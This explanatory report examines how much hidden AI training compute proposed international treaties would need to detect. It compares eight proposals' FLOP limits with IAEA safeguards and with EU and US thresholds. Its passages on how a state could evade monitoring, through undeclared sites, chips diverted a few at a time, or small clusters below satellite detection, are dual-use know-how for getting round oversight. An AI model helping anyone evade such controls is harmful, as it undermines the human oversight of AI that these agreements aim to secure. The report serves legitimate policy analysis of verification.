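# How much hidden AI computing must a treaty catch? Detection goals in proposals for international compute agreements

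## What a detection goal is and what AI agreements would have to detect

Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have drafted international agreements that would cap the computing anyone may use to train an AI model, or the number of AI chips anyone may hold outside monitored sites. The drafters fear that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because their makers lose control of them. A government that accepts such a cap will want to know whether it would notice a rival's violation. A detection goal specifies how large a violation monitoring must catch, how soon, and with what probability. Nuclear inspectors have used such goals for decades, but very few of the AI proposals that set caps include a complete one.

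No cap on AI computing is in force between states as of early December 2026. The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The plan for November was to share testing methods and open a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

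When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. That measure limits computing, but Washington imposed it without Beijing's agreement. An incident channel carries whatever each side chooses to report. If both sides accepted a cap on computing, either could cheat in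 secret, and the other would have to detect it.

### Why the proposals target computing

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, a company needs algorithms, data, skilled people and computing. Algorithms and data can be copied at almost no cost. Computing on this scale requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips in one place, with the power supply and cooling to run them. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) calls a large training run a "reasonably visible industrial event". It also takes coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished.

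The chips also come from very few firms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that turns them into AI accelerators. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these accelerators need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors counting AI chips as they left the factory would therefore have few factories to visit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification by two of its staff recommends that inspectors track chips in preference to data centres, because many data centres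 never train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

All this makes computing easy to observe, but it doesn't show how dangerous that computing is. The most capable models tend to be those that developers train on the largest scale, and MIRI acknowledges that this makes training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for ability. Daley adds that the proxy will not work forever. Reasoning models, which use more computing when they answer a question, can gain new abilities without a new training run. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so counting the chips at a site doesn't reveal what the operator does with them.

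### The units

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or group of chips.

Chips vary in speed, so the proposals often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip that runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of AI chips that can work together on one task.

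A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10^18 FLOP/s. No real training run keeps every chip fully busy, but if the cluster achieves 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, it performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds). A cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches the same total in three days, and one of 100 needs about ten months. An inspector therefore can't work out what size of cluster to look for from a cap on total FLOP without assuming how long a cheater is willing to wait. Size matters to the inspector because it affects what can be detected from outside, such as power use. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously, and 1,000 draw about one.

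### The four parts of a detection goal

A detection goal specifies how large an undeclared run monitoring must catch, with what probability, and how quickly. Daley expects these three questions to dominate any negotiation over a compute threshold. A complete goal also specifies the rate of false alarms that the parties will tolerate.

The quantity is the smallest violation that the parties insist on detecting. In effect, they accept that they may miss smaller ones. The time allowed for detection has to be shorter than the time a cheater needs to achieve his aim. In the example above, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in three days, so a yearly inspection would find a finished model. In Daley's terms, detection after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no longer a warning.

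Detection probability is the chance that monitoring catches a violation of the stated size if one occurs. When monitoring finds no violation, the likelihood that a country is complying also depends on how likely it was to cheat, so a detection probability of 90% does not mean that the country is 90% likely to be complying.

A detection goal should include a false-alarm probability, because an inspectorate could otherwise catch every violator by accusing every owner of a large building. Statisticians call the probability of a false alarm α and the probability of a miss β, so the detection probability is 1 − β. With evidence of a given quality, an inspector can lower one only by raising the other; lowering both takes more evidence or better instruments. Even a small α produces many false alarms when there are many sites to inspect. If inspectors test 1,000 honest sites and one dishonest one,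 with a false-alarm probability of 1% and a detection probability of 90%, they should expect about eleven findings, ten of them wrong. Each wrong finding would lead to a diplomatic incident, or at least a demand to open a building whose owner has legal secrets to protect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has put numbers on all four parts. Its measure of quantity is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 2001 edition lists three goals for detection time: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that contain no substantial amount of fission products (the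 intensely radioactive by-products of a reactor), three months for the same materials still mixed with those products, as in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or transmutation. The customary detection probabilities in 2001 were 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"); the 2022 edition lists 90%, 50% and 20%. The tolerated false-alarm probability was 5% or less in the 2001 edition, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as a typical value.

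These figures are a useful yardstick partly because the reasoning behind them is public. The significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in processing, so it is not simply the critical mass. The time goals are based on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming it already has the plants, has tested the process and has built the rest of the weapon. Together these assumptions form a threat model, an explicit account of who might do what and with which resources. The IAEA estimated seven to ten days for material already in metal form and one to three weeks for pure compounds, but it set the goal for both at a month, which makes some concession to what inspectors can manage.

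The nuclear detection probabilities apply only to accountancy, the checking of declared stocks, in which an inspector samples items from a known list. Setting the probability at 90% determines how many items to draw. The IAEA cautions that the probability it achieves may be lower, because the measurement must also reveal that a sampled item has been falsified. Among the AI proposals, Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme for sampling known chips comes closest to this kind of calculation. Neither the IAEA's calculation nor Shavit's covers how likely inspectors are to find a building that isn't on any list.

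Governments also have to decide how much certainty is enough, because instruments can't settle that question. Daley recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had derived either number. Each number reflected a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

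### What a treaty forbids, what parties declare, what inspectors can find

Proposals often fail to distinguish between three figures. The training limit is the amount of training compute above which an agreement forbids a run. The reporting level is a lower amount, above which a developer must declare the run or cluster, obtain a licence for it or accept monitoring. The third figure, part of the detection goal, is the smallest violation that monitoring must be able to find.

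Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and tabulated the first two figures. Only four give either figure; the others concentrate on verification methods and leave the threshold open. One proposal that gives figures, the 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors runs above 10^22 FLOP and clusters of 16 or more H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the forbidden total, so one such cluster is hardly a threat to the limit. The low cluster threshold gives a margin of safety, since many small clusters can add up to a large one.

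The reporting level does not imply that inspectors could find a secret cluster of 16 chips, and the agreement does not necessarily fail if they cannot. Tax law requires people to declare income that no auditor would ever discover, and the requirement still does some good. The problem arises when readers mistake the reporting level for the smallest cluster that monitoring can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. That is more than 600 times the size at which the Scher draft begins monitoring, and a site that large could exceed the draft's training limit in three days.

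### Three ways to break an agreement

A party that wants to train a forbidden model can build or keep a cluster at a site it never declares. It can divert chips from the factory or during delivery, so that they never reach the location listed in the records. Or it can use a declared, monitored site for an unreported training run. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement along the same lines. Each violation requires a different unit of measurement and a different kind of evidence.

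| Violation | Quantity that a detection goal would state | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | Size of the cluster, in H100-equivalents or megawatts | Satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers |
| Diverted chips | Number of chips missing over a given period | Factory inspections, production records, a register of chip locations |
| Undeclared training at a declared site | Training compute of the run, in FLOP | Inspectors on site, logs of chip activity, reruns of declared work |

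Nuclear safeguards are divided in much the same way. The IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if it has found no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, or undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. The agency also plans for combinations of these. One of its examples starts with the diversion of declared spent fuel, continues with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and ends at an undeclared site. A state could divert chips in a similar way, and could do so a few at a time so that the losses wouldn't stand out in any one month's accounts.

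The three violations also depend on one another. Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning implies that if inspectors could account for every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement took effect. They would be looking for chips already hidden by then, because no secret cluster could grow afterward. A run spread over many sites doesn't fit neatly into these categories, since each site may fall below the reporting level. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from the search for a clandestine cluster.

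A single detection probability for a whole agreement would therefore be misleading. Suppose monitoring has a 90% chance of catching undeclared training at declared sites, a 90% chance of catching diverted chips, and a 20% chance of catching hidden sites. A cheater who knows this will build a hidden site and face only a 20% chance of being caught. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more attention to controlling monitored facilities than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

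As training methods improve, a run that stays below the limit, and so violates nothing, can produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. In ten years, 10^24 FLOP of training will probably produce a much more capable model than it does now, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be no more dangerous than they are today.

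## The training limits proposed and the dangers they are set against

The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is based on an estimate of how much a bomb requires. To set a training limit the same way, a drafter would start from a dangerous ability, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or doing AI research without human help, and estimate how much training compute produces it. Drafters of AI agreements name many dangerous abilities, but none of the explanations discussed below includes a firm estimate of this kind. The drafters mostly judge how dangerous existing models are and set the limit somewhat above or below the compute used to train them.

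### Eight proposals and their figures

Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a complete treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It bans all models, civilian or military, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers may train models between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP if they show that they follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and forecasts of dangerous abilities. The treaty separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at most or all intellectual tasks), regardless of how much computing was used.

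*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft agreement mentioned earlier, written for MIRI. The draft limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and post-training, which is further training of an existing model to improve its skills or behaviour, to 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the same figures.

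In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) argued that humanity should choose not to build AI that outperforms people across the board. The figures in the table below come from the essay's March 2025 revision, retitled *Keep the Future Human*.

The figures for the other five proposals come from two reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) covers Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and the proposal of the campaign group PauseAI. Koopmanschap and Barten cover a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors. A dash in the last column means that the review gives no reason for the figure.

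| Proposal | Date | Training limit (FLOP) | Reporting level (FLOP) | Speed cap (FLOP/s) | Reason stated for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge | 2023 | 10^23 outside a joint international laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone | none listed | none listed | – |
| Trager and colleagues | 2023 | none listed | 10^24 | none listed | – |
| Miotti and Wasil | November 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | none | Compute stands in for ability; Miotti adds that 10^24 is about the size of ChatGPT |
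| PauseAI | 2024 | none listed | 10^25 | none listed | Aims at models likely to exceed GPT-4 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | none listed | none listed | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024; figures from the April 2025 edition | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19; licence needed from 10^17 | – |
| Aguirre | March 2025 revision | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20; reports due from 10^18 | Larger than any model trained by then |
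| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 2025; unchanged in May 2026 | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | none; monitoring from 16 H100s | Nobody knows the dangerous amount, so stay below models in use |

Aguirre's speed cap limits how fast a trained model computes its answers. He wants to keep AI from working so much faster than people that they can no longer follow or supervise it. A limit on training compute doesn't prevent this, because an operator can speed up a model of any size by running it on more chips.

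The table omits the four proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that leave the limit open: Wasil and colleagues (2024), Baker and colleagues (2025), Harack and colleagues (2025), and Scher and Thiergart (2025). Engineers can reasonably leave the number to negotiators, but without a limit no one can tell whether a set of methods is good enough. For example, satellite images might be enough to police a limit of 10^27 FLOP but nearly useless for policing one of 10^24.

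The highest figure in the table is a million times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from comparing reporting levels with bans. Scholefield and colleagues compare the points at which regulation begins, so they list Miotti and Wasil's proposal at 10^21 FLOP. The ban in that proposal begins a thousand times higher, at 10^24 FLOP.

The proposed bans take effect at thresholds from 10^23 to 10^27, a factor of ten thousand. Bilge's treaty sets the lowest threshold but lets a joint international laboratory continue up to 2.5 × 10^25. Excluding Bilge's ban, the thresholds differ by at most a factor of a thousand. The reporting thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25, also a factor of ten thousand.

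The proposals also don't all use the same unit. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while Aguirre counts 16-bit operations and notes that the performance of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic. Negotiators would have to agree on a definition before any of these numbers had a clear legal meaning, but the choice of unit explains only a small part of a thousandfold difference.

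### Reasoning from existing models

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) defends a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and recommends that only an international consortium be allowed to train models above it. Miotti wrote the paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in late 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

The paper supports the figure with three observations. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated that computers would match the human brain's processing power around the 2020s. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 99th on a verbal college-entrance test. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it could come within two or three years. Miotti adds that the ban would affect few people because the vast majority of AI development uses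 far less than 10^24 FLOP.

This evidence supports the view that dangerous systems may be near, but someone who accepts that view could just as well choose a limit of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP as 10^24. Moravec extrapolated the speed of computers, which implies no particular total for training without further assumptions, and the forecasts are about dates. GPT-4's exam results show what could be done with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twenty times Miotti's limit. Aguirre cites that estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

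Miotti also writes that a limit set too low would allow human-level AI to emerge outside the consortium, while one set too high would delay safe work. Miotti has these two effects reversed, and the error remains in the 2025 revision.

In the 2023 version of his essay, Aguirre came closer to linking an amount of computing to a level of ability. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does, a range that matches very rough estimates of the brain's computing capacity. A brain running at 10^16 FLOP/s for thirty years would perform about 10^25 operations, roughly the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Aguirre suggested that 10^25 FLOP might therefore mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them.

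The match is suggestive but weak evidence, because estimates of the brain's capacity are loose and nothing guarantees that a machine learns as much per operation as a person does. It also doesn't show what ten times as much training would produce. Aguirre conceded that nobody knows how far AI can advance before people irreversibly lose control of it. The threshold might be the next generation of models or the one after that. He wanted to stop at GPT-4's level because stopping would get harder as more capable systems came into use and developers raced harder.

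Sixteen months later, the revised essay proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. According to a footnote, the figure was chosen because it exceeds the training compute of any model to date, and a better understanding of how ability grows with compute might justify a larger or smaller one. The revision still calls for a precautionary approach, on the same grounds as before. The essay thus paired the same principle with a cap at the frontier in 2023 and a cap well above the frontier in 2025, which shows that precaution is a reason to stop early but doesn't determine where to set the cap.

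PauseAI also measures danger against GPT-4. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its threshold covers models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, though PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that this part of the rule may be hard to enforce.

The same review describes a framework convention proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which avoids the problem by setting no compute figure. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only a joint international laboratory may develop AI. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody may until adequate safeguards exist. This is the most direct way to tie a limit to the danger, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure. Somebody would have to judge how risky a model would be before it was trained.

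### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the figures in the Scher draft. According to the paper, an agreement would ideally limit the abilities of AI systems directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. They can estimate training compute before a run begins, which also makes a compute limit harder to break by accident.

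MIRI wants the world to have the most capable AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Setting a numerical training limit on that basis would require knowing how much training compute yields a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, and MIRI says nobody knows this.

The obvious tool for an estimate is a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates training compute to a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Developers use these curves to forecast a large model's performance from experiments on small ones. One obstacle MIRI sees to using them for a treaty is that an error score on text doesn't by itself show what a model can do in the world. To connect the two, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), whom MIRI cites, consider how small the error must become before a model's writing is indistinguishable from a person's. Others relate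 compute to scores on standard tests, but this helps only if the tests reflect real tasks, and such tests are notoriously hard to design.

The other obstacle is that a scaling law holds only while training methods and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks reliable predictions might become possible once an agreement had halted that progress. But negotiators would need the predictions before the agreement, when they are least reliable.

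MIRI therefore describes its limit as a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. It is also betting that runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, would be too small to produce one even if researchers secretly improved their methods in breach of the agreement.

It is unclear how close existing models are to being dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence suggested that AI was speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

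Slowing AI development sharply means setting the training limit below the compute used to train models already in wide use. MIRI cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. People could keep using existing models and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP, a separate limit.

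Scher and colleagues also argue that if the limit is too low, the world loses some benefits until the parties raise it, but if it is too high, someone may train a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would take far more intrusive measures. They also expect that delaying an agreement would make monitoring harder, because more chips will be in circulation and governments may start building secret facilities that probably don't exist yet.

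This is a good argument for erring on the low side, but it supports a ban at 10^23 or 10^21 FLOP as well as one at 10^24. It implies only that the limit should be no higher than the compute used to train models now in use, and leaves the exact number to judgment. The argument against a lower limit is the value of the AI that the world would give up, which MIRI doesn't try to calculate. The reporting level has a clearer lower bound, since MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't cross it by mistake.

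A fixed training limit permits more capable models over time, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate MIRI cites. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 4.4 × 10^23 after two. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal, and by then a legally trained model might equal or surpass one of the models MIRI wanted to stay below. MIRI acknowledges that models at the limit will be more capable by that time, perhaps much more, and treats this as a reason for choosing a low limit.

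The argument also depends on existing models being safe enough. MIRI wrote that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Each new generation puts that judgment in doubt, because the agreement would let people keep using whatever models existed when it began. If one of those models could already do AI research on its own, keeping new models smaller would offer little protection.

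*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bars activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, on the ground that nobody can be sure when further progress would produce it. *Article IV* on the same site, which covers AI training, allows the agreement's executive council to authorise exemptions by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medicine. These may include runs above the 10^24 FLOP limit, so an inspector who found a run of that size would need to check whether the council had approved it.

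### Should the limit follow the danger or the means of enforcement?

MIRI did consider how easy its limits would be to monitor, and decided not to give this much weight. It accepts that the consideration favours higher limits, since inspectors would notice 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP far more easily than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24. It even says that the smallest clusters its draft covers, of 16 H100s, probably can't be monitored reliably. It takes some comfort from the time that such a cluster would need to reach the limit, which it puts at 730 days. (The earlier figure of about five years assumed that the chips achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit speed; MIRI's implies roughly the full 16-bit speed.)

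When MIRI posted its reasoning on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader objected that enforceability should be a central consideration. The reader thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence. A single H100 performs that many operations in about 27 hours. No inspectorate could prevent training runs that small, so the reader wanted a plan that doesn't depend on preventing them.

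The objection points to a real limitation of MIRI's approach. If the dangerous amount of computing is below what inspectors can find, lowering the legal limit to match it does little against a determined cheater, the party that most needs stopping. The lower limit would still bind honest developers and give a government grounds to act if a whistleblower comes forward.

Setting the limit by what inspectors can detect has the opposite weakness. Suppose that inspectors could reliably catch secret runs above 10^26 FLOP and that 10^25 was enough to train a superintelligence. A limit of 10^26 would then be easy to verify, but a developer could build a superintelligence without breaking it. A cap on training compute can work only if training a dangerous system takes more compute than the smallest violation that monitoring can catch. Negotiators can influence both amounts, by improving monitoring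 or by slowing the research that reduces the compute required, but choosing a different limit changes neither.

Scher and colleagues try to keep the dangerous amount of computing from falling by restricting research into more efficient training methods. Under their draft, inspectors would also check that monitored runs use only approved methods. This partly answers MIRI's critic, because the agreement is meant to keep 10^20 FLOP from ever being enough to train a dangerous system. The answer fails if 10^20 FLOP is already enough, or if the bans on research are harder to enforce than the limits on computing.

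One argument for a higher limit is that fewer actors could afford to break it. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, which many companies and some individuals could afford. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more actors can break the agreement and enforcement costs more. They add that the search for hidden sites is likely to fail first.

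The size of a hidden cluster matters in the same way. The cluster of 10,000 H100s that reaches 10^24 FLOP in three days would need about eight years to reach 10^27. Inspectors would have many chances to interrupt the longer run, but no chance of stopping the shorter one.

Aguirre argues for a high cap partly on these grounds. He wants limits that are as unambiguous as possible, with practical verification and enforcement. His plan would place requirements on only a few large companies, and because the chip supply chain is so narrow, checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms. A government that wouldn't accept inspectors in every university computing centre might accept this. But a high cap is also more likely to exceed the amount of computing that is dangerous.

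Another reader of MIRI's post warned that policymakers may dismiss its limit as extreme, because it is well below the thresholds at which existing laws in Europe and California treat a model as especially risky. The same reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf said the post had focused largely on the safety analysis. That is fair, but the analysis mostly shows how little anyone knows, so MIRI's choice of 10^24 is a judgment about how to act under that uncertainty.

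### What separates 10^24 from 10^27

The training limits proposed by Scher et al. and Aguirre differ by a factor of a thousand, although both wrote in the same year and considered the same models. Neither had better evidence than the other about what a given amount of training produces, but they expect their limits to serve different purposes.

Aguirre's cap is a last line of defence against runaway development that ends in superintelligence. He doubts that a cap can prevent human-level AI from disrupting society unless it is quite low, and he leaves that danger to other rules. The cap can be high because those rules provide most of the protection. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers were not at fault, and would need to demonstrate safety to get the licence they required.

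MIRI has no such confidence in regulators. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including any authority that might issue licences, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. They want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and keep it stopped for decades if necessary. If no test can show that a large model is safe, the limit has to exclude every model that might be dangerous.

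Scholefield and colleagues recommend an intermediate approach, a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold triggers audits of the model and of its developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risk was unacceptable. If the threshold were set somewhat too low, this treaty would give developers some extra paperwork, whereas MIRI's draft would stop them from building the model. The scheme depends on reliable audits, though, and the same review reports that Britain's AI institute doesn't consider current tests able to certify a system as safe. Much of the disagreement over where to set the threshold is therefore about whether anyone can tell a safe large model from a dangerous one.

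The same training limit can also have different effects in different treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use doesn't pause AI development, because models trained under it keep improving. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and the MIRI draft both set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would let research on training methods continue and review the limit at least once a year, while the MIRI draft would also restrict that research. A developer could therefore build a much more capable model while complying with Miotti and Wasil's treaty than while complying with MIRI's.

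Finke is mainly concerned with how an agreement should end, and envisages raising the cap in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. Governments that trust this process have less reason to fight over the opening figure, since a limit that proves too strict won't last, but if they suspect that the limit will never rise, they will bargain for a high one at the start. For one calculation, Finke assumes a limit equal to what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so this figure is also based on existing practice.

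The growth of frontier models explains only part of the gap. It may help explain why Aguirre's proposed limit rose from 10^25 in 2023 to 10^27 in 2025. But MIRI chose 10^24 in 2025, the same limit Miotti and Wasil had chosen two years earlier. Miotti's name is on proposals at both ends of the range. The April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* sets a limit of 10^27, while the September 2025 revision of *Taking control* still recommends 10^24.

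A threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears in half of the table. PauseAI, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would begin regulation or reporting at that level, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would set their ban there. Training GPT-4 took about twice as much compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk.

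## Limits taken over from national and European law

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. American lawmakers have written similar thresholds. Like the AI Act, these impose duties on large training runs but don't cap their size. Several proposals for international agreements use thresholds of about the same size, sometimes for a ban. Whether a ban can safely use a threshold from a reporting law depends on how legislators chose it and what they wanted it to do.

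### What the laws require

| Law | Threshold (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on plans, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
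| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Safety duties for the developer | The governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Safety plans, incident reports | Signed December 2025 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its maker can show otherwise. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the same class, using criteria that it says include test results and the number of users.

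These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order was the first government measure to include a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

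The order sets a lower threshold for biology because small specialised models can also be dangerous. The same article gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of possible poisons in less than six hours when researchers reversed its goal. In some fields a dangerous model may need so little computing that no compute threshold is practical. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach the biology threshold of 10^23 operations in about a month, so a treaty that banned biology models above that threshold would require inspectors to find clusters of that size.

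California's SB 1047 adopted the order's general figure of 10^26 and added a rule for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model with its own duties. The governor vetoed the bill, but the state later passed the lighter SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Both laws kept the 10^26 figure, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force.

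The European threshold may not last as long. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. No revised figure appears to have followed.

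### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, sort possible thresholds by whether they target models beyond, at or below the frontier, meaning the largest models of the day. They put the frontier in mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU targeted models at the frontier, while the United States targeted models beyond it.

The threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the leading models when the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model of this size then cost tens of millions of euros. The threshold therefore also kept small firms and universities outside the rules.

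The American figure is about five times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above that figure. Heim and Koessler write that the order's thresholds were "designed to capture future models". But by one estimate, a biological model had already passed the lower threshold.

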